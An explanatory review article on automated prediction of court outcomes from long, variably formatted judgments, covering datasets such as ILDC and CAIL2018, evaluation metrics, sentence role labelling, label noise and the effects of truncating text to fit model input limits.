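# How reliable is automated prediction of court judgments when the documents are long and vary in format?

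## What is legal judgment prediction, and what does a model need to do it?

In legal judgment prediction, a computer model takes text about a court case and outputs a predicted outcome. The text usually comes from a published judgment, since courts put many judgments online but seldom release the rest of the file. Judgments are hard to work with because they often run to thousands of words, follow no common layout, and are written partly to justify a decision the judges have already made.

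Researchers disagree about how much of that material a model may see. Strickson and De La Iglesia, in *Legal Judgement Prediction for UK Courts*, define the task as predicting the outcome "given only the case document", which allows text written after the court has decided. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, say a model should not rely on information that becomes available only after the decision. A system can do very well under the looser definition without helping someone decide whether to sue.

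A model's output depends on the court. For appeal courts, the model usually predicts one of two outcomes, allowed or dismissed. The Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC), which contains about 35,000 Supreme Court of India cases, is labelled this way. For Chinese criminal cases, the model predicts the applicable article of law, the charge and the prison term. For the UK Employment Tribunal, *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024) uses four labels: the claimant wins, loses, partly wins, or "other". Watson and colleagues later split 13,253 of the tribunal's judgments into 33,158 separate claims, because one judgment may uphold a claim for unpaid wages and reject one for discrimination.

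The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg decides whether a state has violated particular articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) describes the usual output for these cases as a row of ones and zeros, one for each article, with 1 for a violation. This format is flawed because a zero can mean either that the applicant relied on the article and lost or that nobody raised it. The output can also be an amount of money. In *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues had models predict the sum in euros that the court awards for suffering and humiliation, for which no published formula exists.

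### The parts of a judgment

Most judgments contain the same five kinds of material, though not always in this order or under headings.

| Part | Content | Does it exist before the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The court's account of what happened | No. The parties have their own accounts, but the court writes this one |
| Arguments | What each side contended | The parties' filings do; the court's summary of them does not |
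| Lower-court ruling | The decision under appeal | Yes, as a separate document |
| Reasoning | How the court applied the law to the facts | No |
| Order | The result | No |

The first row surprises people because the text describing the events in a case does not precede the judgment, even though the events do. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) explain why in *Legal Judgment Prediction*. Each side revises its account in response to the other's, witnesses depart from their earlier statements, and the court decides whom to believe where the parties still disagree. The court then writes down only the facts that bear on the legal rules it considers relevant. A lawyer advising a client before the judgment cannot read that version.

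The Strasbourg court is unusual in publishing a document about some cases before it decides them. For roughly 15 to 20% of applications, it sends the government a summary of the applicant's account of the facts and a list of questions to answer, according to *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* by Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues. These "communicated cases" often appear years before the judgment. They give only the applicant's side, whereas the facts in the final judgment also include the state's.

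Researchers who work from finished judgments therefore have to withhold parts of them from the model. Pu and colleagues kept the facts section and removed the claims for compensation, the government's replies, the court's reasoning on the award, the order and any tables of sums. They also gave the model the list of violated articles, which is known only from the judgment, so their task starts after the applicant has already won.

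Cutting a judgment down to its facts section removes other material that judges rely on. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners. The court accepted that the interference had a basis in Turkish law because the parties did not dispute this in their submissions. The model had only the facts and the relevant legal framework, not the submissions, and it concluded vaguely that the interference was probably unlawful.

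### Three tasks that share the name "prediction"

*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022) distinguishes between outcome identification, outcome-based judgement categorisation and outcome forecasting. An invented case illustrates the difference. A bus company dismisses a driver after a collision. A labour tribunal orders the company to take her back, the company appeals, and the High Court dismisses the appeal.

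In outcome identification, the software receives the whole judgment, including a closing line such as "the appeal is dismissed", and reports "dismissed". This is useful for compiling statistics. *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) notes that a keyword search can often do it.

In outcome-based categorisation, also called outcome classification, a researcher deletes the order and the reasoning, and the model has to infer "dismissed" from the High Court's account of the collision. But the High Court wrote that account knowing the result. If it wrote at length about the company's failure to keep maintenance records, that may be because the failure decided the appeal.

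In outcome forecasting, the model predicts a decision that the court has not yet made. For example, a month before the hearing, the driver's lawyer gives the model the tribunal's ruling, the company's grounds of appeal and her own reply. A researcher can imitate this with decided cases if every input document predates the decision.

Researchers still disagree about what to call these tasks. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* calls its task "prediction" because the input leaves out explicit information about the outcome. Medvedeva and McBride, who found that only about 7% of 171 papers used data suited to predicting decisions, would not accept this. Their argument is stronger, because a judgment with the result deleted is still text that did not exist before the judgment, so the tribunal data supports outcome classification rather than prediction.

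### Who would use it

*Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the users of legal language models into judges, lawyers and the general public. A litigant might want to know whether a claim is worth bringing, and a lawyer might want a second opinion before advising a client to settle. Court staff could use a model at the filing stage to sort cases by complexity and assign them to the right procedural track. Strickson and De La Iglesia suggest a system that helps judges while they draft a judgment. Medvedeva and McBride oppose any use of such systems by judges in deciding cases, even to check a decision they are about to give.

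Each of these people has different documents. An applicant to Strasbourg has a personal account of events and the rulings of the national courts, probably in the national language. A law firm has its own written submissions. Users can learn something from a test score only if the test used the kind of text they would have.

### How a model learns from past cases

A neural text classifier is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a program enters the text of a decided case into the formula, which produces a probability for each possible outcome. The program measures how far those probabilities are from the actual outcome, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of these steps, the researcher stops training and tests the model on other cases. The weights come to reflect whatever features of the text go along with the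 outcome, whether or not those features have anything to do with the law. They can include the document's layout or a phrase judges often use when they are about to dismiss a case.

The formula works on numbers, so software first divides the text into tokens, the units a language model processes. A common word is one token, and a rarer word is split into several. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. Every model has an input limit, the largest number of tokens it can process at once.

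Nearly all current models are transformers, a design from 2017. Their central operation, attention, calculates how much weight each token should give every other token in the input. Doubling the length of the text therefore quadruples the number of these calculations, which is one reason early transformers accepted only short inputs.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model that much of the legal work relies on. BERT is an encoder, which means that it turns a passage into numbers that represent its meaning and does not write text. Its makers first trained it to fill in hidden words in ordinary unlabelled text. A researcher then fine-tunes it by adding one output layer, with slots for "allowed" and "dismissed", say, and continuing the training on labelled cases. BERT can take in at most 512 tokens, or about 380 words. Longformer, a later encoder for long documents,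 can take in 4,096 tokens, according to *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (Greco and Tagarelli, 2023).

The Strasbourg texts that Raina and colleagues used, which combine the facts and legal framework of each case, average 4,993 words. That is roughly 6,700 tokens, or 13 times BERT's input limit.

A large language model is larger than an encoder and, unlike an encoder, generates text one token at a time and follows written instructions. A user can therefore describe the case and ask for a decision with reasons, without fine-tuning the model. The prompt can include no worked examples (zero-shot prompting) or a handful (few-shot prompting), such as the five labelled claims Watson and colleagues used. Current models commonly accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, enough for almost any single judgment. Raina and colleagues gave the full texts to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's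 second most capable model at the time, without having to shorten them.

Using the full text of a case has not always made predictions more accurate so far. In the euro awards that Pu and colleagues studied, always guessing the median award from the training cases gave an average error of €11,006. The best prompted language model reduced this to about €10,800. A fine-tuned encoder that combined the text with extracted case features had an error of €10,074, and a decision-tree method that used only the features, without the text of the facts, had the lowest error at €9,881. The comparison is not quite even because the encoder and the trees were trained on 10,217 past awards, while the best prompted model worked from instructions. Systems that process numbers as strings of tokens are also known to handle sums of money poorly.

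### How to score a model

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the court's. It is misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other.

Suppose a court hears 1,000 appeals and dismisses 800 of them. Model A predicts "dismissed" every time, whatever the text. It is right 800 times, an accuracy of 80%, but it identifies none of the 200 successful appeals. Model B predicts "allowed" for 240 appeals and is right about 120 of them. It misses the other 80 successful appeals and correctly predicts 680 dismissals, so its accuracy is also 80%.

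Two other measures separate the models. The F1 score looks at one outcome at a time and combines precision (of the cases the model marked "allowed", how many the court did allow) with recall (of the appeals the court allowed, how many the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all outcomes, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. Model A scores 0.89 on dismissed appeals and 0 on allowed ones, which averages to 0.44. Model B scores 0.87 and 0.55, for a macro-F1 of 0.71.

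The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) puts all four kinds of right and wrong answer into one number. Write TP for allowed appeals that the model marks as allowed, TN for dismissed appeals marked as dismissed, FP for dismissed appeals marked as allowed, and FN for allowed appeals marked as dismissed. Then:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The result ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means the answers are uncorrelated with the outcomes. For Model A the fraction is zero over zero, which by convention counts as 0.

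| | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (always "dismissed") | 80% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Model B | 80% | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Some published results resemble Model A's. Across 22 freedom-of-expression cases, Raina and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 agreed with the Strasbourg court 77 to 82% of the time, depending on the prompt. The court had found a violation in 77% of them, so always answering "violation" would have matched the accuracy of two of the three prompts and got one fewer case right than the third. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* reports an F1 of about 75 out of 100 for claims that succeeded and about 10 for claims that failed.

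People find the task hard too. Mumford and colleagues paid 41 final-year students, most of them in law, to read the facts of fair-trial cases and say whether the court had found a violation. Their accuracy was 51% and their MCC 0.09. Answering "violation" every time would have given 60% accuracy. The students were not practising specialists, but the result suggests that a facts section often does not contain enough to determine the outcome.

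### From the 1960s to language models

In 1963, Reed Lawlor wrote in the American Bar Association's journal about using computers to predict judicial decisions. In 1974, Ejan Mackaay and Pierre Robillard applied the nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts that a new case will have the same outcome as the past cases most similar to it.

Research on predicting rulings from the text of judgments began to grow quickly in 2016, when Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues published a study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Medvedeva and colleagues report that the study's input included passages of the court's argument that referred to the outcome, which inflated its scores. A corrected model averaged 75% accuracy over nine articles of the Convention. In 2017 Daniel Katz and colleagues predicted US Supreme Court rulings with about 70% accuracy. Instead of text, they used variables that experts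 had coded by hand and that are in principle available before the ruling.

CAIL2018 is a large dataset of Chinese criminal cases used for legal judgment prediction. *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018) describes a competition whose organisers started with 5.7 million criminal documents, then dropped rare charges and cases with several defendants. They could extract the facts and results easily because Chinese courts write to a standard format, and few other courts produce such uniform documents. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) puts the dataset at 2,676,075 cases, covering 183 articles of law and 202 charges. *CAIL2018* (2018), the paper that released it, described it as the largest of its kind.

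BERT appeared in the same year, and Ilias Chalkidis and colleagues applied neural models to Strasbourg cases in 2019. BERT-style encoders then dominated until large language models arrived, and researchers still use them. Rosen and Culotta, for example, used the original BERT to read clerks' notes in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, which tried forecasting on 2,533 criminal cases from a US city. Their model uses everything on the record so far to predict what will happen at the next hearing, such as a bond decision or a guilty plea. It reached an F1 of 0.57, pooled over 20 kinds of event, against 0.18 for guesses based on how common each event is. The 0.57 is somewhat generous because the scoring gave the model the number of events to expect at each hearing.

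## How do judgments differ in format, and can software find their parts?

A researcher must find where the reasoning and the order begin and end before withholding them from a model. With tens of thousands of judgments, only software can do this, and its accuracy depends partly on how uniformly the court writes. The same software often extracts the outcome, so a parsing mistake can corrupt both the text a model learns from and the outcome it learns to predict.

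### Courts with and without a set format

Chinese civil judgments, like the criminal ones in CAIL2018, are easy to split into parts. In *Automatic Judgment Prediction via Legal Reading Comprehension*, Long, Tu and colleagues (2018) collected 100,000 divorce cases from a public database of Chinese judgments and trained a model called AutoJudge on them. A plaintiff in a divorce usually makes several pleas, such as for the divorce itself, custody and maintenance. AutoJudge predicts whether the court will support or reject each plea, so it needs the facts, pleas and results as separate pieces of text.

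Typographical features mark where each part of the documents starts, so regular expressions (search patterns such as "take everything between this phrase and that one") were enough to extract all three parts. The program used similar patterns to find the parties' names and roles in the formatted header, and replaced each name with a marker such as "plaintiff" or "daughter". The extraction produced 185,723 labelled pleas, of which the courts had supported 52%. Most of the judgments did not cite the specific articles of law that applied, so Long and colleagues chose likely articles by their similarity to the facts and checked 100 cases by hand.

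Taiwanese judgments are less regular. Liu, Lin and colleagues write in *Functional Classification of Statements of Chinese Judgment Documents of Civil Cases* that they "do not follow a very strict format", although they typically share some sections. Among 6,679 cases about family maintenance, the central part of the judgment ranged from one paragraph to more than ten. But judges did have habits of wording, such as usually beginning a paragraph on the applicant's claims with the word for "applicant".

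Liu and colleagues turned these habits into rules that label whole paragraphs. They trained one classifier on the rule-made labels and another on labels from an annotator with a law degree, then tested both on sentences that the annotator had labelled. The classifier trained on rule-made labels reached a macro-F1 of 0.765, and the one trained on the annotator's labels reached 0.817. Rules like these recover much of the structure, but they mislabel any sentence that has a different function from the rest of its paragraph.

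*SLJP* (Madambakam, Rajmohan and colleagues, 2023) says that Indian judges follow no particular format and lists this among the drawbacks for prediction in India. *Indian Legal NLP Benchmarks* (2021) says that style varies by judge but most judgments have an inherent structure. These descriptions are compatible, because a judgment can move from facts to reasoning to order without headings or stock phrases to mark where each part ends. *Identification of Rhetorical Roles of Sentences in Indian Legal Judgments* (Bhattacharya, Paul and colleagues, 2019) adds that the court's reasons often alternate with the precedents and statutes it cites.

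Software also cannot rely on headings alone to find the parts of a judgment. Dutch judgments have sections for facts, for the court's assessment and for the decision, but Sheth, Spanakis and van Dijck (2026) found in *It Depends on the Task* that the function of the text often changes from sentence to sentence within a section. In one assessment section, the court concludes that a borrower will no longer have any income from her business. Annotators marked this sentence as a material fact, so a program that copied only the section headed "facts" would miss it.

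### Building the Indian corpus

*ILDC for CJPE* (Malik, Sanjay and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers built ILDC, a corpus of judgments from the Supreme Court of India, which has no fixed format for them. Each step relies on an assumption about how a judgment looks and can fail when a judgment is written differently. The examples of failure below are mostly hypothetical because the paper's main text does not report how often each one happened.

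Malik and colleagues downloaded all publicly available Supreme Court of India cases from 1947 to April 2020 from Indian Kanoon, a legal search website. The documents vary in format and length and contain spelling mistakes, because clerks typed them during hearings. A search pattern for "dismissed" will not match "dismised". Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Hong Kong criminal judgments for *HKJudge*. One website stored some older judgments as scanned images, which text-recognition software read with many errors, so they took those texts from the judiciary's own system.

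Malik and colleagues left India's lower courts out of ILDC because those courts' judgments have no common structure and many may be in regional languages. ILDC therefore covers the more uniform Indian judgments, but most litigation takes place in the courts it omits. *Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) reports that 45.5 million cases were pending in the district and subordinate courts in March 2025, compared with 81,598 in the Supreme Court.

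Malik and colleagues used regular expressions to delete the opening block of each judgment, which contains the case number, the judges' names and the dates. They also anonymised the names of judges and parties, because legal experts had told them that a judge's identity can strongly indicate the outcome. If a judgment opens unusually, the pattern may leave a judge's name in the text, and the model can learn that judge's record. A pattern that deletes everything before a certain phrase can also remove facts if the phrase comes late.

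Supreme Court judgments state the result near the end, so Malik and colleagues deleted the closing sections that state it directly and kept the reasoning in ILDC. A program that cuts too little leaves the result in the model's input, while one that cuts too much also removes part of the reasoning. Some judgments have no single closing passage to cut. Xuan and colleagues note that in Hong Kong judgments, explanations can come between several rulings within one paragraph.

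To label each case, the program searched the deleted text for wording that showed whether the court had accepted or rejected the appeal. Such wording may refer to a different proceeding. In ILDC case 1962_47, one sentence says that the Supreme Court had accepted an appeal, but this was an earlier appeal, and the court was now rejecting a request to review it. Malik and colleagues say that such cases can confuse even legal experts. A search pattern that matched the same wording in a closing section would record the wrong result.

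One judgment can decide several petitions with different results. Malik and colleagues labelled a case "accepted" if at least one petition succeeded. If five landowners appeal over compensation and the court raises the award for only one, the case is labelled "accepted" even though the other four lost. Splitting judgments into separate claims, as Watson and colleagues did for the UK Employment Tribunal, avoids this problem but requires more parsing.

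It is hard to tell how many ILDC cases have mixed outcomes, meaning that their petitions were decided differently. The corpus has a smaller training set of 5,082 cases, in which all petitions in a case had the same outcome, and a larger one of 32,305 cases that includes the smaller. The paper describes the larger set as containing appeals with different decisions. But every mixed case is labelled "accepted", and only about 42% of the 27,223 additional cases have that label, so at most about 11,400 training cases, or 35% of the larger set, can be mixed.

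The same model, tested on the same cases, reached 77.8% accuracy after training on the larger set and 75.1% after training on the smaller one. The larger set's labels are coarser, but having six times as many examples apparently outweighed that loss of precision.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Wrong labels in a test set change the measured accuracy even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model is truly right 80% of the time and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. The test counts an answer as correct in two situations:

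- The model is right and so is the label: 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.
- The model and the label are both wrong, and because there are only two outcomes, they agree: 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01.

Measured accuracy is therefore 77%. If *a* is the true accuracy and *e* the share of wrong labels, then:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 5% of the test labels were wrong at random (*e* = 5%), a perfect model would score only 95%. The errors would also narrow the gap between models, since true accuracies of 80% and 85% would be measured as 77% and 81.5%. The best ILDC model had a measured accuracy of 78%, so at this error rate its true accuracy would be (0.78 − 0.05) / 0.90, or about 81%.

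This calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to the text, which is unlikely when they come from formatting. A pattern that misreads one judge's usual closing phrase will misread it every time, in both training and test cases, so the model can learn the mistake.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 cases, 50 have the wrong label. The model predicts the true outcome in 760 of the 950 correctly labelled cases. In the other 50, it gives the wrong label 40 times, because it has learned to repeat the labelling error, and the true outcome 10 times. Its measured accuracy is 80%, since 760 + 40 = 800 answers match the labels, but it predicted the true outcome in only 760 + 10 = 770 cases, or 77%. These systematic errors make the model look better than it is, whereas the random errors made it look worse.

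Malik and colleagues asked five legal experts to predict the outcomes of 56 ILDC test cases. The most accurate expert agreed with the label in 55 of them, so few of those 56 labels are likely to be wrong. But the sample is too small to rule out a 5% error rate across ILDC, because at that rate about one in five samples of this size would contain at most one wrong label.

A researcher can measure the error rate directly by drawing a few hundred judgments at random and having a lawyer read the full order in each. It would be sensible to draw extra judgments with unusual formats, such as very old cases or cases with several appeals, and report their error rates separately.

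### Labelling the role of each sentence

Where headings and stock phrases are unreliable, a program can classify each sentence by its role in the judgment, such as fact, argument, reasoning or ruling. This is called rhetorical role labelling. A person first labels the sentences in some judgments, and a model learns from these examples to label sentences in others.

Researchers have not agreed on a list of roles. Bhattacharya and colleagues use seven: facts, the lower court's ruling, argument, statute, precedent, the reasons for the decision and the present court's ruling. *LegalSeg* (Nigam, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) also uses seven, but separates the petitioner's arguments from the respondent's and includes "none" for sentences with no relevant role. An expanded Indian scheme from 2022 has 13 roles, according to *A Study of Prior Case Retrieval* (Sha, Sivanesan and colleagues, 2026). Sheth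 and colleagues use four roles plus "none", and Xuan and colleagues use 26. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) reports that other researchers have labelled Hungarian, UK and US Supreme Court decisions.

The same word can mean different things in different schemes. Nigam and colleagues use "argument" for what a party contends, while Bhattacharya and colleagues use it for the court's own discussion of the law as it weighs the parties' arguments. The meaning of "fact" varies even more. In the Hong Kong scheme, it includes the parties' arguments and, in appeal judgments, what the lower court found and ruled. Training a "facts-only" model on Hong Kong labels would therefore include the decision under appeal in its input, which the first Indian scheme puts in a separate category.

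Bhattacharya and colleagues introduced a hierarchical BiLSTM-CRF to legal texts to label each sentence with its role. The model represents the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers. A BiLSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence both forwards and backwards, adjusts these numbers to reflect the surrounding sentences and scores each sentence for each role. A conditional random field (CRF) adds scores for pairs of neighbouring roles, based on how often one follows the other in the training judgments. The model then chooses the series of labels with the highest total score for the whole document. Labelling a sentence in the middle of the facts as a ruling lowers the total, because rulings usually come at the end.

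A program must divide the text into sentences before it can label each one by its role, and legal abbreviations make that difficult. The tool that Bhattacharya and colleagues used split sentences correctly about 90% of the time. If it joins two sentences that have different roles, no single label can be right for both.

A large language model can do the labelling without this machinery, from a prompt that defines the roles.

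### How accurate is the labelling?

The table gives the best results from the five studies described above that scored labellers separately for each court or country. Its rows come, in order, from the studies by Bhattacharya, Nigam, Liu, Xuan and Sheth and their colleagues.

| Courts | Judgments | Roles | Best labeller | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Supreme Court | 50 | 7 | BiLSTM-CRF | 0.8 to 0.9 |
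| India, Supreme Court and high courts | 7,120 | 7, including "none" | BiLSTM-CRF | 0.77 |
| Taiwan, maintenance cases | 820 | 4 | BERT | 0.82 |
| Hong Kong, criminal cases at five court levels | 4,000 | 26 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72 |
| Netherlands, 16 types of court | 100 | 4, plus "none" | RobBERT, a Dutch encoder | 0.68 |

Choosing among 26 roles is harder than choosing among four, and the "none" category adds difficulty, so these scores do not rank the courts by how tidily they write. Sheth and colleagues found that their main model mislabelled a third of the test sentences, and 61% of those errors concerned whether the sentence had a relevant role at all.

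The macro-F1 of 0.77 for India should be treated with caution, because Nigam and colleagues list an accuracy of only 62% for the same model. Macro-F1 can exceed accuracy by this much only if the model does much better on rare roles than on common ones, but they report in their error analysis that the models favoured the common ones. Two of their other models had slightly higher accuracy, at 64%.

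Results from large language models vary widely. Nigam and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2, an open model from 2023 with 7 billion adjustable weights. It had a macro-F1 of 0.09 and an accuracy of 39%. That accuracy equals the share of "none" sentences in the test set, so the model may have answered "none" nearly every time. In the Dutch study, three open models with 7 to 12 billion weights that were prompted but not fine-tuned did worse than the fine-tuned encoders.

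In Hong Kong, the larger models Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 77.2% and 76.8% of sentences correctly, compared with 64 to 65% for BERT-type models trained on the task. Both larger models are commercial products from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Xuan and colleagues conclude that every model they tested fell noticeably short of their expert annotators, who agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.8. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.

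An average over all roles can hide large differences between them. The figures below are for the Dutch system with the highest overall score. It uses one model to discard irrelevant sentences and others to recognise each role. It also uses the section heading.

| Role | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Parties' submissions | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Court's reasoning | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
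| Ruling | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The ruling is the easiest part to find, probably because courts use a small set of phrases for it. Facts are much harder to find. Of the 260 sentences the system marked as facts, 90 were something else, and it missed 127 of the 297 sentences that did state facts. Researchers can therefore rely on such software to a fair extent to delete the ruling, but not to keep only the facts.

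On Taiwanese judgments, the best classifier had an F1 of 0.81 for the applicant's claims and 0.65 for the other side's response. It assigned 838 of the 3,021 response sentences, or 28%, to the part where the court applies the law to the facts. Judges often restate a party's position before accepting or rejecting it, so the response and the court's reasoning can have nearly the same wording. Xuan and colleagues similarly note that in Hong Kong judgments, whether a passage is fact or reasoning often depends on who is speaking.

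Headings slightly improved the automatic labelling of Dutch judgments. Sheth and colleagues counted how often each role appeared under each type of heading in the training judgments and combined these frequencies with the model's own probabilities. This raised the macro-F1 of a simpler one-step version from 0.668 to 0.677, and the gain was larger when someone had already removed the irrelevant sentences. Context also helped in the Indian study, where an encoder that read one sentence at a time had a macro-F1 of 0.49 and one that also read the two preceding sentences reached 0.58.

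People also disagree about some of these boundaries. One of Bhattacharya and colleagues' annotators marked 367 sentences as the lower court's ruling. Another annotator agreed on 294 of them but marked 47 as facts and 25 as reasoning. This pair agreed less than any other, though they agreed on nearly everything else.

### From a wrong label to a wrong prediction

The bus driver's case from the previous section shows how a labelling error spreads. Suppose the High Court's judgment contains this sentence: "The company kept no maintenance records and so could not show that the driver was at fault." This is reasoning, because the court is explaining why the company loses, but it is in the past tense, mentions events and comes right after the account of the collision.

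Suppose the BiLSTM scores a sentence 0.55 for reasoning and 0.45 for fact, and the previous sentence is a fact. In the training judgments, the sentence after a fact is another fact 90% of the time and reasoning 10% of the time. Multiplying the scores by these rates gives 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.41 for fact and 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.06 for reasoning. This is a simplified version of what a CRF does. The program therefore labels the sentence a fact, even though reasoning scored higher on the wording alone.

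A filter then keeps only the sentences labelled as facts, so this sentence enters the training data of a supposedly facts-only model, along with similar ones from other judgments. The model learns that when an employer "could not show" something, its appeal usually fails. The same labeller made the same kind of mistake in the test cases, so the phrase helps predict the outcome there too and raises the test score.

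The driver's lawyer has no such sentence to give the model before the hearing, so the model is likely to be less accurate for her than it was in testing. Measuring how much of the published accuracy depends on text like this requires separate tests of prediction itself.

Sheth and colleagues also tested a labeller on text from which people had already removed the irrelevant sentences. Of the 252 sentences it marked as facts, 51 were actually submissions, reasoning or rulings. When the labeller instead mislabels a fact as reasoning, the filter removes it, and the model's input may lack the event that decided the case.

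Some judgments lack an entire role, such as the facts or the reasoning. Sha and colleagues worked with Indian judgments that already had role labels. They found usable facts in 799 of 827 judgments in one group and usable reasoning in 3,882 of 4,319 in another. About one judgment in ten in the second group had no usable reasoning, either because the court gave little or because the labelling missed it. A program that expects every judgment to have every part must either feed the model an empty field or drop such cases, which makes the test set more uniform than the court's real output.

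### Does labelled structure improve prediction?

Nair and Anish tested this with Vichara, a system for Indian appeals. Vichara first labels each sentence with a BiLSTM-CRF, using the seven roles of Bhattacharya and colleagues. A language model uses the sentences marked as facts to identify who is appealing and what they want. It then lists each decision it finds in the whole document, with the issue, the result and the court. The system discards the lower courts' decisions, summarises what the present court decided and compares that with what the appellant wanted. Vichara's task is outcome classification, since it looks for the court's own findings.

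Using GPT-4o mini, Vichara correctly predicted 80.36% of 56 ILDC cases with all its stages and 79.12% without role labelling, a difference of less than one case. The version without labels also loses the final sentence of the court's ruling, which Vichara normally finds by its label, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of role labelling. Nair and Anish had a second test set of 3,044 cases but did not use it for this experiment. They describe every stage as contributing to performance, but the evidence is too weak to show that for role labelling.

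Removing the list of decisions made a bigger difference in Nair and Anish's test, lowering accuracy to 71.65%, or about five fewer correct predictions than the full system. Knowing which court decided what may help more than knowing the role of each sentence, at least in appeals, where the text describes several rulings. The test covered only 56 cases, so this result also needs repeating.

Work on searching for precedents offers little extra support, partly because even a clear gain in search would not prove a gain in prediction. Sha and colleagues report that combining several roles finds relevant earlier cases better than using one role or the full text. But in their own baseline test, a simple word-matching method on the full text did better than their final role-based system, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.74 compared with 0.61. This measure is 1 when a relevant case always comes first.

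Sheth and colleagues recommend that anyone predicting outcomes choose a labeller with high precision on rulings, to keep noise out of the result. They say that this is their judgement and that they did not test it on prediction. Some models for long judgments approximate the structure by grouping similar passages instead of using role labels.

None of these studies isolates the effect of format. Comparing AutoJudge with the ILDC models would not isolate it either, because their documents also differ in length, language, type of case and legal system. The Chinese fact descriptions average about 100 words, while the documents in the larger ILDC set average 3,231 tokens. A direct test would change only the layout of each judgment, for example by removing the headings, merging paragraphs or moving the header, and check whether the prediction changed.

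## What is lost when a long judgment is cut to fit a model?

BERT accepts up to 512 tokens, enough for a whole Chinese fact description of about 100 words. Most judgments are far longer, so the software drops whatever exceeds the limit, which researchers call truncation. The effect on prediction depends on how much text is dropped and whether it would have helped predict the outcome.

### How much of a judgment fits

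In *Exploring Large Language Models and Hierarchical Frameworks*, Prasad, Boughanem and Dkaki (2024) measured the length of documents from three courts. They counted tokens with the tokenizer of GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights. Each of the last two columns shows an input limit divided by the average document length.

| Test set | Text supplied | Average tokens | Longest | 512 tokens cover | 2,048 tokens cover |
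|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILDC | Judgment without its closing order | 5,238 | 55,703 | 10% | 39% |
| European Court of Human Rights | Facts only | 2,401 | 20,835 | 21% | 85% |
| US Supreme Court | Court opinion | 12,597 | 124,955 | 4% | 16% |

A BERT-type model takes at most 512 tokens from each document, so it processes at most 10% of the text in the ILDC test set. The share may be larger for a typical document, because a few very long ones raise the average length. *Improving Legal Judgement Prediction in Romanian with Long Text Encoders* (Masala, Rebedea and Velicu, 2024) uses judges' summaries of disputes over bank fees. These summaries average 2,201 tokens but have a median of 1,161, so 512 tokens cover 23% of the average length and 44% of the median.

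Test documents can also be longer than training documents. The US opinions average 8,291 tokens in the training set and 12,597 in the test set, so a limit of 2,048 tokens covers about a quarter of the average training opinion but only about a sixth of the average test opinion.

A 512-token limit holds less text in some languages. In English, 512 tokens hold about 380 words, while *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments* (2025) equates 300 words of Swiss case facts with 500 to 520 tokens. The token count also depends on the model's vocabulary. Masala and colleagues found that the documents a client files in a fee dispute average 14,280 tokens for a Romanian legal encoder and 24,047 for Llama 2, a general model whose vocabulary splits Romanian words into more pieces.

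### Which part to keep

Suppose the High Court's judgment in the bus driver's case is 5,000 tokens long and the model can read 512. A developer has four basic choices:

- Keep the start (tokens 1 to 512), which introduces the parties and the collision.
- Keep the end (tokens 4,489 to 5,000), where the court explains why the company loses.
- Keep 256 tokens from each end and skip the 4,488 between them.
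- Sample the middle, perhaps the company's grounds of appeal, usually together with text from one or both ends.

Malik and colleagues compared five ways of selecting text from judgments in ILDC. They trained a separate BERT model on each selection and tested all five on the same 1,517 cases, about half of which had succeeded.

| Tokens kept | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| First 512 | 57.7% | 0.591 |
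| First 128, middle 256, last 128 | 60.5% | 0.632 |
| First 256, last 256 | 62.1% | 0.648 |
| Middle 256, last 256 | 63.7% | 0.655 |
| Last 512 | 67.2% | 0.683 |

The macro-F1 is higher than the accuracy because Malik and colleagues calculated it from average precision and average recall instead of averaging the F1 scores.

BERT was more accurate when more of its 512 tokens came from the end of the judgment. Using the last 512 tokens instead of the first 512 gave about 145 more correct predictions. The two selections with 256 tokens from the end are too close to rank, since each accuracy has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The end helps because it consists largely of the court's reasoning, which isn't available when someone needs a forecast.

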